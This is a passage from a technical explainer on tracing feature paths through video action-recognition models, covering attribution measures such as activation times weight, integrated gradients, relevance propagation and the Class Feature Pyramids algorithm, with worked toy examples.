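# Tracing the feature paths behind a video model's action classification

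## What a feature path through a video classifier is

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a clip, a short stack of video frames, and assigns its action to one of a fixed list of classes. The answer alone doesn't show which of the intermediate results computed in the network's many layers mattered. A feature path is an attempt to identify the ones that did. The analyst starts from the score of one class, finds the internal units that contributed most to it, then finds the earlier units that fed into those, and continues back towards the pixels. A unit is any internal part whose activity one can follow: a channel of a convolutional layer, a neuron, an attention head, or a concept, which is a pattern in a layer's activity that recurs across clips and that a person can recognise. A link is a measured influence of one unit on a unit in a later layer.

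For a clip of someone washing their hands, a path might look like this (the example is invented):

```
score for "washing hands"
└─ hands rubbing under running water     late layer
   ├─ hands                              middle layer
   │  └─ skin tones, finger-like edges   early layer
   ├─ tap                                middle layer
   │  └─ bright curved edges             early layer
   └─ moving water                       middle layer
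      └─ flicker drifting downwards      early layer
```

When an analyst names the units in a feature path, the path becomes a concept hierarchy that shows which simpler concepts combine into later ones. The network itself contains something like "channel 212", and calling that channel "tap" is a claim that needs its own evidence. The hierarchy is useful in practice because it can reveal missing concepts. If the path for "washing hands" had no moving-water branch, the classifier might be assigning that label to any clip with hands near a tap.

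### A clip in a 3D convolutional network

A clip of 16 frames is a block of numbers with a width, a height and a length in time, and three colour values at every point. A 3D convolutional network processes it with kernels, which are small blocks of learned weights. A 3 × 3 × 3 kernel covers a 3 × 3 square of pixels in three successive frames. At every position and time, the network multiplies each of the kernel's weights by the value beneath it, adds the products, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The results form that kernel's activation map.

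The time dimension lets a kernel respond to movement, which a 2D kernel cannot do because it covers only a single frame. If a kernel's weights for one frame are equal and opposite to its weights for the next, a still picture gives zero and a change in brightness gives a large value.

Each layer has many kernels and so produces many maps, or channels. A kernel in the next layer runs over all of these channels, with a separate slice of weights for each one. A feature path follows these slices backwards. Deeper maps are usually coarser, and each value in them depends on a larger piece of the clip. For example, two stacked three-frame kernels span five frames.

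After the last convolutional layer the network typically pools: it averages each map over all positions and times, which leaves one number per channel. Every class has its own list of weights over these channels. The raw score for class c, its logit, is

`z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · a_k`

where a_k is the pooled activity of channel k, w_ck the weight that class c gives to it, and b_c a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

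`p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)`

A toy network has three channels in its last layer, for hands, tap and moving water, with pooled activities of 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The class "washing hands" weights them by 1.5, 0.8 and 1.2 and adds no constant. The products are 3.0, 0.8 and 3.6, and they sum to a logit of 7.4. If the two rival classes have logits of 5.4 and 3.4, the probability of "washing hands" is about 0.87. The three products are the simplest example of contributions, which are shares of a later value credited to earlier units.

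3D convolutional networks were the leading video models when researchers began to trace paths through such models. In *Class Feature Pyramids for Video Explanation*, Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019) described 3D convolution as one of the dominant ways to handle time, and they designed their tracing method for it.

### The same clip in a video transformer

Video transformers have since replaced 3D convolutional networks as the leading systems. Ho and Madden (2025), in *DejaVid*, found that transformers with 600 million to 6 billion parameters topped the leaderboards of the two main action benchmarks. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) gives a reason for the change: a 3D convolutional network covers only a limited stretch of time, whereas a transformer can relate any two parts of a clip directly.

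A video transformer first cuts the clip into space-time patches. If each patch covers 16 × 16 pixels in two frames, a 16-frame clip of 256 × 256 pixels yields 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 patches. A learned projection turns each patch into a vector called a token, and the model also encodes the patch's position in space and time. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. A single head can therefore carry information from a token showing a tap in frame 2 to a token showing a pair of hands in frame 12. The other part of the block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that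 processes each token separately. Its hidden units are usually called the transformer's neurons.

Both parts add their result to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a block does this:

`x ← x + sum of the heads' outputs`
`x ← x + MLP(x)`

The running vector x is the residual stream. Whatever an early head adds to it remains available to every later block, so a link can skip many layers. Many 3D networks also have skip connections, but in a transformer every block has them.

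Many designs compute class scores from a classifier token, an extra token that belongs to no patch. They multiply its final vector by the class weights, as a 3D network does with its pooled channels. Other designs average all tokens. Recent work often trains the encoder and the classifier separately. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) keeps a large pretrained encoder fixed and trains a four-block probe on top, with a learnable query token in place of the classifier token. A path traced back from a class score in such a system passes through the probe before it reaches the encoder. The published accuracies also come from averages. On one benchmark, *V-JEPA 2* averages the logits over 24 versions of a video (eight time segments with three crops each), so a path traced through one clip accounts for one of the 24 terms.

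Each token corresponds to a position in the clip, but it can carry information from elsewhere in the clip. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that the feature maps of V-JEPA 2 were noisy and matched the scene only in places. They suspected that the tokens of visible patches, which the training objective left unsupervised, had come to hold summaries of the whole clip. When they added a training loss on those tokens, a linear readout became much better at labelling the regions of a picture, and its score on a standard segmentation test rose from 22.2 to 33.9. This result fits their suspicion, and it means that a bright token over the tap in an activation map is weak evidence that the model used the tap.

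### What a heatmap leaves out

The most familiar way to explain a visual classifier is to colour the parts of the input that mattered. *Saliency Tubes* (2019) does this for 3D networks. The method takes the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, multiplies each by its channel's weight for the chosen class, drops channels whose weight is below a threshold, and adds up the rest. It then stretches the result to the size of the clip and lays it over the frames.

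One of the paper's examples is a 16-frame kitchen clip labeled "open door", run through a network fine-tuned only on verbs. The overlay is bright on the moving hand at first, fades while the hand travels, and brightens again when the door swings. It stays bright where the door was, even after the door has left the picture. The paper interprets this as the network responding more to the area of motion than to the object. That is plausible, but the last layer is coarse in time and each of its values depends on many frames, so some of the late brightness may come from earlier frames.

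Even a perfectly sharp overlay would show only places and times, not whether the bright region stands for a hand, a hinge, a moving vertical edge or some combination of these, because the method has already added the channels together. Stergiou and colleagues pointed out that visually similar classes therefore light up the same region, since they share most of their active channels and differ in a few. "Washing hands" and "washing dishes" could produce nearly the same heatmap. To tell them apart, a feature path keeps the channels separate and traces what feeds each one.

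### Parts of a model and families of labels

The word "hierarchy" causes confusion in this literature because researchers also use it for hierarchies of labels. For example, swimming is a kind of water sport, and a water sport is a kind of sport. These relationships between labels don't depend on any neural network.

Gulshad, Long and van Noord (2023), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition*, built such a hierarchy into a classifier called the Hierarchical Prototype Explainer, or HIPE. They added a layer of prototypes to a 3D convolutional network. Each prototype is a learned pattern that stands for a typical piece of video. The layer scores how closely any part of a clip matches each prototype, and the model uses those scores to classify the clip. It has prototypes for classes, their parents and their grandparents. For UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos, the three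 levels have 101, 20 and 5 classes. A viewer who has never heard of a daf can learn from the parent level that "playing daf" involves percussion, and from the grandparent level that it involves a musical instrument.

HIPE has an advantage over methods that explain a finished network from outside, because its prototypes take part in the prediction. But the researchers fixed the tree of labels before training, so its shape doesn't show what the model learned. The tree also links categories to subcategories, such as "musical instrument" to "percussion", whereas a concept hierarchy here links parts to the wholes computed from them, as when a unit for moving water feeds into a unit for washing.

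### Active, built on, responsible

People draw feature paths to support claims of quite different strength, and the same picture can go with any of them.

The weakest claim is that the units on the path were active while the network processed the clip. Activation maps show directly whether this is true. The claim rules out little, because hundreds of channels may be active at once and many may have no effect on the classification.

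A building claim is the stronger claim that the late unit computes its value from the earlier ones. Joint activity cannot establish this. Hands and taps appear together in most washing clips, so a "hands" channel and a "tap" channel will tend to fire together even if no weight connects them. Testing the claim requires examining the weights between the units, or changing one unit and checking whether the other changes. Class Feature Pyramids, the kernel-by-kernel method of Stergiou and colleagues, uses the weights.

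The causal claim is that these units produced the answer. The basic test is ablation. One runs the clip and notes the logit, then sets a unit's activity to zero, or to its average over many clips, and runs the clip again. The drop in the logit is the unit's effect. In the toy network above, removing the moving-water channel lowers the logit for "washing hands" from 7.4 to 3.8. This drop of 3.6 equals the channel's contribution exactly, because the network only averages, multiplies and adds between the last layer and the logit.

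In earlier layers, this agreement no longer holds. A later kernel may set a negative sum to zero, so that removing one input changes nothing, or another unit may supply the same information. A large contribution in an early layer is therefore only a hypothesis about causes until someone tests it by intervening. Even interventions need care, because setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no real clip produces. Such problems are the reason for the full set of faithfulness tests.

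It also matters whether the claim is about a class's score or about the model's preference for that class over another. Suppose "washing dishes" gives moving water the same weight as "washing hands" does, 1.2. Ablating the channel then lowers both logits by 3.6 and leaves the odds between the two classes unchanged. Moving water would be a cause of the high score for "washing hands", but not of the model's preference for it over "washing dishes".

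### Two datasets, two demands on time

The units found along a feature path depend heavily on the model's training data. Two benchmarks recur in this subject, and *Image-to-Video Transfer Learning based on Image-Language Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, names them as the most widely adopted. The usual measure on both is top-1 accuracy, the share of videos for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct.

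Kinetics-400 has 400 classes of human action and, according to *VideoSEMA* (2026), around 240,000 training videos from YouTube, each about ten seconds long. Typical classes include "playing guitar" and "riding a bike", which can often be identified from a single frame. Some classes differ mainly in the object. *VideoSEMA* discusses a clip of a person peeling potatoes that a competing model classifies as "peeling apples". The hand movements do little to distinguish these two actions.

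Something-Something-v2 has 174 classes and 168,913 training videos, according to *PKS^4* (2026). Its labels describe an action without naming the object, as in two that *MOOSE* (2025) quotes, "pushing something from left to right" and "pretending to put something on a surface". A single frame of a hand against a cup fits a push in either direction, so telling the two apart requires the order of the frames. Similarly, in an example from Ho and Madden, a film of a door opening shows a door closing when played in reverse.

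The difference shows up clearly in accuracy. *V-JEPA 2* compares image encoders, which process frames one at a time, with encoders trained on video, using the same kind of probe for all:

| Encoder | Trained on | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | images | 87.3% | 49.9% |
| DINOv2 | images | 83.6% | 50.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 (ViT-g, 256 pixels) | mainly video | 86.6% | 75.3% |

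SigLIP2 is slightly ahead of the video model on Kinetics-400 and 25 points behind it on Something-Something-v2. The encoders had different training data, so the gap is not a pure measure of motion. Something-Something-v2 also contains appearance cues. SigLIP2 encodes each frame separately and still gets half the answers right, while guessing would score under 1%. However, the probe on top receives all the frames and can do some comparing itself.

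Accuracy on the motion-heavy benchmark, Something-Something-v2, has also risen with the move from convolutional networks to transformers, though unevenly. *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026) lists SlowFast, a 3D convolutional network, at 63.1%, just above the early transformer TimeSformer at 62.5%, and the later transformer Swin-B at 69.6%. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report 77.7% for a current transformer, which reaches 87.7% on Kinetics-400. *InternVideo-Next* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports another current transformer that scores higher on Kinetics-400, at 88.4%, but lower on Something-Something-v2, at 73.0%.

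A comparison that holds the architecture fixed is more informative for path tracing. In *Video Understanding by Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same cutting clip to copies of one transformer trained on different datasets. The copy trained on Kinetics-600, a larger relative of Kinetics-400, attended to the nearby ginger, garlic and coriander, while the copy trained on Something-Something-v2 attended to the knife's movement. With only one clip and one kind of heatmap, this illustrates static bias (reliance on things visible in a single frame) but doesn't measure it. An analyst who traced "cutting" through the Kinetics copy and found only vegetable features might have traced it correctly, but would have learned little about the other copy.

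## Choosing the output, the units and the measure of contribution

Before tracing a path, an analyst has to choose which output the path explains, which clips it covers, what counts as a unit, and how to measure a contribution. Two analysts who choose differently can get different paths for the same clip and network without either making a mistake. For example, one might explain the score for "washing hands" while the other explains its lead over "washing dishes", or they might differ in whether they follow channels or directions in a layer's activity.

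### Probability, logit or logit difference

Take a toy network that chooses between "wash" and "pour". Its last layer has three units, for hands, rubbing and water.

| Unit | Pooled activation | Weight, "wash" | Weight, "pour" | Contribution to "wash" | Contribution to "pour" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rubbing | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
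| Water | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Logit | | | | 8 | 7.4 | 0.6 |

A path traced from the "wash" logit ranks rubbing and water level highest, followed closely by hands, while one traced from the logit difference, "wash" minus "pour", contains only rubbing. Both paths are correct. Like the moving-water channel that "washing hands" shared with "washing dishes", water raises both scores equally, so it cancels in the difference. Stergiou and colleagues observed that visually similar actions share most of their active channels, so a path from a single logit will mostly show what those actions have in common.

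A single logit also has no natural zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on work with language models, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. A logit difference has a fixed meaning, because its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. The difference of 0.6 makes "wash" about 1.8 times as probable as "pour". For a language task, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of 3.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 33.

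Probability takes the rival classes into account, but it distorts the size of a unit's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a unit that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The distortion is extreme near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22. That is more than the whole "wash" logit in the example, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point.

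The derivative of the probability shows where both properties come from. For a target class t and a unit with activity a,

`∂p_t/∂a = p_t(1 − p_t) · [ ∂z_t/∂a − Σ_s α_s · ∂z_s/∂a ]`

where s runs over the rival classes and α_s is the share of the remaining probability that goes to rival s. The bracket is a logit difference against a weighted average of the rivals. With only two classes it is the plain logit difference. The factor in front equals 0.25 when the probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so it shrinks every contribution as the model becomes more certain.

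Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, used image classifiers to test whether the weighted difference finds different evidence. In one experiment, they took a network trained to tell bird species apart and selected pictures in which the second-ranked species had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that counted in favour of that species and blurred the rest. The species' probability relative to the top one rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when they chose the regions by tracing back from the logit, and to 0.76 when they traced back from the probability. The logit heatmaps for the two species looked much alike, whereas the probability heatmaps were almost complementary.

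The logit difference also has weaknesses. It can grow because the target's logit rises or because the rival's falls, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. It also depends on the choice of rival; against "playing guitar", for example, water would probably matter a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several outputs and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Zhang and Nanda report such a disagreement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), where the same intervention on GPT-2 XL made one word position look much more important by probability than by logit difference.

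### One clip or many

A path can describe a single clip or a whole class. In the last layer, the weights are the same for every clip, so a unit's average contribution equals its average activation times its weight. This equality does not hold in earlier layers, because a kernel may output zero for some clips and a positive value for others. An analyst who wants a class-level path should therefore trace each clip and average the contributions, rather than average the activations and trace once.

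A unit's average contribution across clips can still mislead. Suppose half the "washing hands" clips come from bathrooms, where a unit that responds to taps contributes 4, and half come from campsites by a stream, where it contributes 0. The average is 2, which describes neither group. A sample of only correctly classified clips will also miss whatever causes the errors.

A single input cannot show how widely the model uses a unit. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found that several channels in an image classifier responded to a watermark across a photograph of a safe. They then searched the dataset for other images in which one of these channels, number 361, contributed strongly, and found watermarks in several more classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". For pictures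 of a puma, the same channel contributed by responding to the whiskers. Someone who had seen only the safe might have deleted the channel as a flaw and made the model worse at recognizing pumas.

### Channels, neurons, heads and directions

In a 3D convolutional network, the obvious unit is the channel, since one kernel produces the channel's whole feature map and responds to the same pattern wherever and whenever it occurs. In a transformer, the units can be MLP neurons or attention heads. Heads are few and easy to list, but each one writes a whole vector, so a large contribution from a head doesn't show which part of that vector mattered.

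The individual coordinates of the residual stream are poor units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, explains that MLP neurons have a special status because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Nothing does this in the residual stream, so one could rotate its axes without changing the computation. To follow a concept there, an analyst uses a direction, a vector φ with as many entries as the residual vector x, and measures the concept's strength as the dot product φ · x.

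Channels and neurons are also problematic because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to concepts that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the unit's activity affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) cites two groups that found such neurons in convolutional image networks.

The leading explanation is superposition: a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. Suppose a layer has two channels and three concepts:

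- hands: (1, 0)
- tap: (0, 1)
- bicycle wheel: (0.7, 0.7)

A cycling clip that shows only a wheel, at strength 1, sets both channels to 0.7. An analyst who follows single channels, and has named them from washing clips, will find "hands" and "tap" but no wheel in the path for "riding a bike". The network can confuse the two cases as well, because hands and a tap at strength 0.7 each would produce exactly the same activity. If wheels seldom appear in the same clips as taps, other evidence in the clip will usually show which is present, and the confusion does little harm. This fits the toy-model experiments of Elhage and colleagues. As *Decom-Renorm-Merge* summarises their result, networks represent more concepts through superposition as those concepts become rarer in the input, but this adds noise that the networks need nonlinear steps to filter out.

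*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes those experiments as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. For large trained language models, Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every concept. For someone tracing a path, the existence of such units matters more than their cause.

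A polysemantic channel can make the traced path misleading, as well as the unit's name, because its inputs are also mixed. If a channel responds to both taps and wheels, some of its strong incoming weights come from earlier units for curved metal and others from units for spokes. A path drawn from weights alone will attach both branches to "washing hands". A path computed on one clip of hand washing is safer, since the spoke units will be barely active and contribute little.

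Two methods for image networks use this difference in inputs. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues' PURE sorts the circuits that feed a neuron into groups and treats each group as a separate virtual unit. Hesse and colleagues, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), split a mixed channel into several real ones by rewiring the network, so that each is active for a single concept.

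Overlap can also cause the analysis to miss a concept. If a concept's contribution is spread over ten channels at 0.3 each, a rule that keeps only contributions above 1 will drop all ten, although they total 3. Clustered concepts and sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of directions from a layer's activity, are attempts to find units that avoid both errors.

### When measures of contribution disagree

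Activation times weight, the measure used in the wash-or-pour table, gives each input's exact share of the sum that a later unit computes before any nonlinear step. This is enough when the later unit is the logit. In earlier layers, each product is a share of only one later unit's sum, so the analyst still has to work out how much that unit affected the logit.

Gradient times activation estimates, in a single backward pass, how far the output would fall if each unit's activity went to zero. It multiplies the unit's activity by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activity changes slightly. The estimate is exact when the output changes linearly as the activity goes to zero, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

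Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the failure with a network of one variable:

`y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)`

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. Let x be the strength of moving water, let h = ReLU(1 − x) be a "dry scene" unit that is active when there is little water, and let y = 1 − h be the score for washing. At x = 2, h is 0 and y is 1. A slight change in x does not change y, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation gives the water a contribution of 0. Setting x to 0 activates h and lowers y from 1 to 0, so ablation gives the water a contribution of 1. Tracing backward by activation times weight also misses the water, because h contributes 0 and the trace stops there. The water matters because it keeps h at 0, which a path that follows only active units cannot show.

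Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method moves from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

`IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα`

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1. The method is also complete, meaning that the contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. One can apply it to an internal layer by treating that layer's activations as the input.

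Integrated gradients require a baseline input and, according to "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", 20 to 300 gradient computations. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image classifiers. For a video model, the baseline could be a black clip, in which case the contributions cover everything visible. It could also be the first frame repeated 16 times, so that the contributions cover only what the later frames add to the score, which may be closer to what an analyst of actions wants to know.

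A second toy function from the same paper, y = min(x₁, x₂), shows how far reasonable measures can differ. The baseline is zero and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The function could represent a unit that activates only when both hands and water are present.

| Measure | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik (average over all orders of adding the inputs) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
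| Ablation to zero, one input at a time | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients credit only the input that sets the limit, while ablation shows that the output needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that counterexamples have since been found to their proofs that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties. It then proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. The uniqueness therefore depends on which axioms one accepts.

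Ablation is the only measure here that intervenes in the model. It needs a separate run for each unit, so ranking a layer of 512 channels takes 512 runs. The replacement value also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average over a dataset slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. For a channel that follows a ReLU, however, zero is at least a value that the channel often takes. Redundancy is a harder problem. Heimersheim and Nanda report that some attention heads in language models become active only when another head is disrupted, and one study found that these backups made up about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation then shows only about 30% of the original head's contribution. Activation patching, which replaces a unit's activity with its activity from another input, allows more precise comparisons.

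### Relevance propagation and its conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a fixed amount and distributes it backwards. If a later unit j has relevance R_j, an earlier unit i receives a share in proportion to what it added to j's sum:

`R_i←j = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j`, where `z_j = Σ_i a_i · w_ij`

The total relevance of unit i is the sum of what it receives from all later units. The rule conserves relevance because the amounts that unit j passes down add up to R_j. Every layer therefore has the same total as the output, except that constants such as b_c absorb a share if the network has them.

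In the wash-or-pour network, the rubbing unit has an activity of 2 and a relevance of 3 for "wash". If hand movement added 1.5 to that activity and skin texture added 0.5, they receive relevances of 2.25 and 0.75. If they had instead contributed 5 and −3, they would have received 7.5 and −4.5, which also add up to 3. Conservation guarantees that the relevances add up to the right total, but not that each one correctly measures an effect. To avoid large relevances that partly cancel each other, some versions pass relevance only along positive contributions.

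The basic rule also fails on y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU unit outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding this failure, but they mean a version that compares activations with a baseline.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" criticizes LRP mainly because it can give different explanations for two networks that compute exactly the same function. This is a serious defect in a heatmap over pixels, but less serious in a feature path, which describes how a particular network computes its output and should differ if the internal steps do.

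### What relevance propagation found on video

Summing relevance over the pixels of each frame shows which moments matter most to the classification. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an early application to a classifier that received only motion information. For a "sit-up" video, relevance was higher in the frames where the body moved up or down.

In *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*, Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) applied the technique to C3D, a 3D convolutional network trained to recognize 487 sports classes on Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos. They explained its predictions on 16-frame clips from 1,000 test videos. In a "tumbling" clip, relevance fell on the hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, and not on the trees behind.

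Averaged over many videos, however, the first and last frames of a clip received more relevance than the middle ones. The researchers named this the border effect. They measured it by fitting a parabola to each frame's average share of the relevance, where a positive squared term means that relevance is higher towards the ends. The term was −0.0005 for an untrained copy of the network and 0.0010 for the trained one, so training had reversed the pattern. The untrained copy controlled for the architecture, which alone would favour the middle frames because they have more connections to the output.

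Anders and colleagues interpret the effect as compensating for the short clips. They tested this by varying the step between sampled frames, from one frame repeated 16 times up to every 32nd frame. The effect weakened as the clips covered more time. When they sampled every second frame, top-five accuracy rose by about 1% from a baseline of 60%, without retraining.

These results fit the interpretation. But when all 16 frames are identical, their content cannot explain why the ends of the clip receive more relevance, so the cause must be how the network weights positions in time. A path through C3D to the last frame is therefore weak evidence that something decisive happened there, unless that frame's share of the relevance clearly exceeds the usual border effect.

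In the same study, Anders and colleagues also computed the squared gradient of the output with respect to each pixel of real video. Both this measure and LRP showed the border effect, but LRP gave slightly more weight to later frames overall (a slope of 0.0007 per frame), while the squared gradient gave more to earlier ones (−0.0012). The choice of measure would therefore have changed an analyst's conclusion about whether the network relied more on the start or the end of a clip.

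### Conditioning the backward pass on one channel

LRP computes a relevance for every channel on its way back, but the final heatmap merges them all. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, separates them with a mask:

1. Run the image through the network and store all activations.
2. Start from the score of one class and distribute its relevance back to a chosen layer.
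3. Keep the relevance of one channel, at all its positions, and set that of every other channel to zero.
4. Continue backwards to the pixels, or stop at an earlier layer and see which channels received the relevance.

Propagating the relevance back to the pixels gives a heatmap for that channel alone. Channels can also be linked by stopping at an earlier layer. The relevance that passes from channel j to an earlier channel i, summed over all positions, measures how much j depended on i for this prediction. Repeating the step builds a feature path. Achtibat and colleagues traced one for a picture that a network had classified as "bee eater", a colourful bird. They started from a channel they named "animal on branch" and traced it to earlier channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown texture and colourful feathers.

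CRP can also separate channels that a path built from activation alone would treat as interchangeable. In another image network, four such channels all responded to buttons and keys, with partly similar activation maps. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for rectangular keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered mainly for typewriters.

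The demonstrations used images, apart from one example on time series. The formula allows the sums to run over time as well as space, as they would in a 3D network. However, the mask isolates a channel, which may not correspond to a single concept. If the channel is polysemantic, the branch is too. Conditioning on a class as well can help, as with the channel that was used for whiskers in one class and watermarks in others.

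CRP has the same blind spots as LRP, so its paths need a causal check. Achtibat and colleagues checked the watermarked safe by successively setting the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero, and found that the watermark helped the classification but did not decide it. The same order suits video, where a measure that needs little compute first narrows thousands of units to a few dozen and ablation then tests those. Barez and colleagues warn that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, so drawing the shortlist from two measures is safer than using one. For a clip with a close rival class, the best starting output is the logit difference between the two classes.

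| Choice | Option | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability | One forward run | Large effects when the model is nearly certain |
| | Logit | One forward run | Whether a unit supports rival classes equally |
| | Logit difference | One forward run and a choice of rival | Evidence that both classes share |
| Clips | One clip | One trace | Whether the path is typical of the class |
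| | Many clips | One trace per clip | Subgroups that the average blurs |
| Unit | Channel or neuron | None, as the network supplies them | Concepts spread over several units, or mixed in one |
| | Attention head | None, as the network supplies them | Which part of the head's output mattered |
| | Direction | A search for the directions | Concepts that the search did not find |
| Measure | Activation times weight | One product per link | Effects through silent units |
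| | Gradient times activation | One backward pass | Units whose effect has levelled off |
| | Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations and a baseline | Anything that the baseline has in common with the clip |
| | Relevance propagation | One backward pass and a choice of rule | Effects through silent units, under the basic rule |
| | Ablation | One forward run per unit | Units for which others can substitute |

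## Stepping back through a 3D convolutional network kernel by kernel

Class Feature Pyramids explains a single class logit on a single clip by tracing a tree of channels back through a 3D convolutional network. Stergiou and colleagues call each move to the preceding layer a back-step. The method measures each channel's contribution with a simplified form of activation times weight. It needs one forward pass and no gradients or retraining, so an analyst can apply it to a trained 3D network.

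The method reduces every activation map and every slice of a kernel to one number before multiplying them. This simplification makes the method fast, but it also causes some of its errors.

### The algorithm

1. Run the clip through the network and store the activation maps of every layer.
2. Choose a class c, normally the one with the highest probability. Multiply each channel of the last activation map by the weight that class c gives to it.
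3. Rescale the products so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.
4. Keep the channels whose rescaled value is above a threshold θ, which the analyst sets.
5. For each channel j that remains, take the kernel that produced it. Pool each slice of that kernel to one number, pool each channel i of the kernel's input to one number, and multiply the two.
6. Rescale these new products, apply the threshold again, and continue to the layer before.

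In symbols, with a_i for the pooled activity of channel i, the products are

`s_i = w_ci · a_i` at the class score

`s_ji = Pool(w_ji) · Pool(a_i)` for kernel j in any earlier layer

and the rescaling, known as min-max scaling, is

`x_i = (s_i − min s) / (max s − min s)`

The toy classifier below has four channels in its last layer, and the class is "washing hands".

| Channel | Pooled activation | Class weight | Product | Scaled |
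|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hands | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rubbing | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Tap | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

A threshold of 0.6 keeps only rubbing, and a threshold of 0.45 keeps rubbing and hands. If the class adds no constant, the logit is 3.9, so the path starts from 46% of the logit at the higher threshold and 72% at the lower one. The tap just misses the lower threshold, with a product only 0.1 smaller than that of the hands. A reader of the finished tree would see hands but no tap, and might conclude that the network ignores taps.

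With θ at 0.6, the next step looks only at the kernel that produced the rubbing channel. Suppose its input also has four channels.

| Earlier channel | Pooled activation | Pooled weight in the rubbing kernel | Product | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin texture | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Finger edges | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| Sideways flicker | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Metal edges | 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0 |

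Finger edges and sideways flicker pass, and the tree now has two levels:

```
score for "washing hands"
└─ rubbing                  1.8
   ├─ sideways flicker      0.7
   └─ finger edges          0.6
```

The 1.8 is a share of the logit, but the method does not pass it down as relevance propagation would, so the 0.7 and 0.6 relate only to the sum inside the rubbing kernel. At θ = 0.45 the tree would also have a branch below the hands channel, and the method would treat the inputs on that branch the same as those below rubbing, even though hands contributes little more than half as much to the logit as rubbing does.

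### Drawing the tree

These trees quickly become crowded. If every kernel keeps ten inputs, three steps can produce up to a thousand links, many of them to the same early channels. Stergiou and colleagues acknowledge that channels in shallow layers connect to so many later kernels that it is hard to draw a readable graph of single kernels. They offer two kinds of picture instead.

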